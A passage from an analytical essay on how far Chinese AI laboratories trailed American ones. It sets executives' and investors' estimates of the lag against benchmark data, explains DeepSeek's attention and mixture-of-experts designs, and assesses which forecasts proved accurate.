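Ordinary use looks quite different. According to Gul, Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of their release, and LongCat 2.0 reached the top three there in June 2026. Price matters a lot in such a market, so these figures show that many people found Chinese models good enough for the money, but not that they used them for their hardest problems.

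Gwern had questioned the ambition of Chinese companies, asking where the will was at Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. Later developments are evidence against that view. By 2026 a phone maker and a food-delivery company were also training large models, and Gul counts dozens of Chinese developers with competitive ones. Gul suggests that China may never have a single company that beats OpenAI at everything, and that different companies may lead in different skills. The clearest example so far is ByteDance in video.

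### What insiders said

The people running Chinese laboratories knew more than outside observers, but their commercial interests and objections to export rules may have biased their estimates. The table compares their estimates, and those of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with the lag on Epoch AI's index at the time. The last column shows this lag as the age of the best American model that a Chinese model had equalled.

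| Date | Speaker | Estimate of the Chinese lag | Lag on the index, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Schmidt | "a couple years" | more than 7 |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | two years | more than 12 |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | two or three years | more than 13 |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | one or two years, as commonly said | about 16 |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | six to nine months | 18, then 3 from 19 September |
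| October 2024 | Lee | five months | 4 |
| November and December 2024 | Schmidt | none, or almost none | 5 to 6 |
| Early 2025 | Lee | three months in some core technologies | 4 when R1 came out |
| October 2026 | Schmidt | about six months | at most 8 or 9 |

The index has no scores for 01.AI's best models, so it may overstate the gap in the middle of 2024. The gap's sudden drop in September came from one release, Qwen2.5-72B. Lee's estimate of six to nine months described that autumn better than either 18 months or three months.

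#### Joe Tsai

Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, gave his two-year estimate in a podcast released on 3 April 2024. *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'* (Le, 2024) reported him as saying that the American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Chinese companies, including Alibaba. The estimate is more believable because it reflected badly on Alibaba. But it also suited the company, which wanted the restrictions lifted and had shareholders to reassure.

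Two months later, Alibaba's own Qwen2-72B equalled GPT-4, less than 15 months after GPT-4's release, so Tsai's estimate of two years looks too long. But GPT-4 had finished training almost 22 months before Qwen2-72B was released, and by that measure the estimate was close.

#### Liang Wenfeng

In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that the best Chinese laboratories might need twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data, or four times as much in total. He thought the gap of one or two years was the wrong thing to worry about.

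DeepSeek's V3 soon outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with far less training compute, so the fourfold compute disadvantage no longer held against Meta. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can say whether it still held against those two companies.

Liang had a motive to describe Chinese companies as imitators, because it made DeepSeek stand out to the young researchers it wanted to hire. But he was modest about DeepSeek too, saying that its V2 model was "quite ordinary" by American standards and had surprised Silicon Valley only because a Chinese company made it. Two years later, minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concluded from them that he sincerely believes in his vision of the technology and has put much of his own wealth into it. That makes it less likely that the 2024 interview was just public relations.

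#### Kai-Fu Lee

Lee, who founded 01.AI and once ran Google in China, told an investment conference in September 2024 that the top Chinese companies were six to nine months behind and the weaker ones about 15 months, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. About five weeks later, he put the gap at five months because 01.AI's Yi-Lightning had passed OpenAI's May version of GPT-4o on the Arena in October.

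Lee said this while launching Yi-Lightning, and he chose a comparison that left out OpenAI's newer o1-preview. Measuring the gap from the American model's release was sound, but he did so for only one pair of models on one test.

Lee's forecast in the same interview was more accurate than his measurement of the gap. He did not expect the gap to shrink, because American companies were training on 100,000 chips and 01.AI on 2,000. TMTPost quotes him as saying that staying about six months behind would be "already a good result", and that a real breakthrough might need an entirely new algorithm. Some of his friends abroad had expected China to fall three, five or even ten years behind.

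R1 made Lee more optimistic. In early 2025 he told Reuters that China was perhaps three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas, such as the software engineering that keeps large groups of chips working efficiently (The Standard's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months*). The gap in overall ability was longer than three months, since Chinese laboratories took over five months to match o1 and almost seven to match o3.

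#### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt changed his mind the most. In October 2023 he thought China was a couple of years behind but would win in the end (Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*, 2023). In May 2024 he told Bloomberg that the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called "an eternity" in his world (CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*).

By November Schmidt had reversed himself. Mao and Patel (2024), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, reported from a Harvard forum that he thought the United States was falling behind. Their direct quotes are milder than the headline. Schmidt spoke of "how we screwed up in this area" and said that Chinese companies seemed to have assembled enough chips "to pull it off". In a Bloomberg interview around the same time, he said he had been wrong to think the United States led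 by two years or more. He named Qwen as a rival to the best American models and thought China had caught up or was "very close behind" (CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*).

Schmidt was right that the gap had shrunk quickly, but he overestimated it in May, when he put it at two or three years, and underestimated it in November. The best Chinese chat models were then about five months behind, and o1-preview's lead over them was longer.

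His latest estimate of the gap is about six months. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports that he gave it at a conference in San Francisco on 22 October 2026 and said that a year or two earlier the gap had been one to two years. He was telling audiences at roughly that earlier time that China had caught up.

Schmidt invests in AI companies, including Anthropic, and has advised the US government on defence technology. On television in December 2024 he said the first thing he would do was make sure the West won, with more money, hardware and people. He could argue for this either to protect a large lead or to regain one just lost, so we can't tell from his interests which of his estimates to discount.

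### How original was DeepSeek?

Liang's distinction between originality and imitation is easier to judge from published methods than from interviews. Three of DeepSeek's methods stand out, and some are more original than others.

The newest in design is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024. When a language model writes, it looks back at every earlier token. For each one it keeps two lists of numbers in memory, a key, which helps decide how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. In a long conversation these lists fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's design stores one short summary *c* per token and works out both lists from it:

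$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,h, \qquad k = W_K\,c, \qquad v = W_V\,c$$

Here *h* is the model's internal description of the token, *k* is the key, *v* is the value, and each *W* is a table of numbers learned in training. If the key and value together hold 2,000 numbers and the summary holds 200, the model needs a tenth of the memory. The interviewers in ChinaTalk's translation said the actual figure was 5% to 13% of the memory used by the standard design. V2 cost about a seventieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo, and its low price set off a price war in China.

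Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had studied how attention methods developed and decided to design an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. One AI researcher told the interviewers that hardly anyone had successfully changed this part of a language model, and that most companies would have rejected the proposal at the start. Western developers noticed V2 half a year before Gwern asked where China's home-grown breakthroughs were. Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, applied V2's training setup to his own models.

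DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design improves on an idea that Western researchers had long used. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and kept some of them switched on for every token to handle common knowledge. Suppose a model has 16 experts and uses two at a time. Splitting each into four gives 64 experts, and using eight of them takes the same amount of computing. The number of possible combinations rises from 120 to over four billion:

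$$\binom{16}{2} = 120, \qquad \binom{64}{8} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{9}$$

This lets each expert specialise more narrowly at no extra cost.

DeepSeek's contribution to reinforcement learning for reasoning was publishing a method. Its researchers knew from o1 that long reasoning would improve results, which removed much of the risk.

In an interview translated by Georgetown University's CSET, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo described R1 as development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed, rather than a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the transformer design behind all these models. He thought that such development might matter more. Lee took a similar view after R1. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* quotes him recalling an old prediction that the United States would lead in breakthroughs while China would be better and faster at engineering.

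That division is too neat for latent attention, which was a new design and not just good engineering, but it fits the overall record better. All three methods made a known kind of model cheaper or reproduced a known ability, and none of them gave a Chinese laboratory an ability that no American one had. By December 2026 Gul was arguing that the slogan "U.S. invents, China scales" no longer explained the technology race, and that perceptions of China "often tend to lag reality by about five years" (Ganglani (2026), in *'U.S. invents, China scales' no longer explains the tech race*). DeepSeek's work of 2024 is good evidence that the slogan no longer explains the race in language models, though Gul was speaking about technology in general.

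### Which forecasts did well

The most accurate forecast was that the gap would stay about the same. From R1 to Kimi K3, Chinese laboratories matched six American record-holders, from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex, after an average of 5.9 months. Lee had predicted about six months because he thought his engineers could keep up with far fewer chips, while Gwern had predicted it because he thought Chinese companies would only ever copy. We can't tell from the size of the gap which explanation was right, but R1 was evidence against Gwern's.

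*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts in September 2026 generally put the American lead at around six months.

Benchmarks were useful for estimating the current gap. Lee based his estimate of five months on the Arena, and it was much more accurate than the two or three years Schmidt had given in May. But a fast rise in scores misled people who took it as a sign that China was about to take the lead. The forum commenter saw Yi-Large in the top ten and expected a Chinese model to be first by December, and Schmidt concluded from Qwen's scores that China had caught up. Neither allowed for the leading developers improving too, as OpenAI did with o1.

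Those who distrusted the scores were right that no Chinese model would overtake Western ones, and partly right about the reason. Alibaba's later Qwen2.5 had memorised test questions. But it learned new arithmetic better than Llama did, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that Alibaba's models were Llama with a few changes. The sceptics were wrong to assume that a model with an inflated score had little real ability, and this left them less prepared for R1 than people who had taken the Chinese scores seriously and subtracted a few points.
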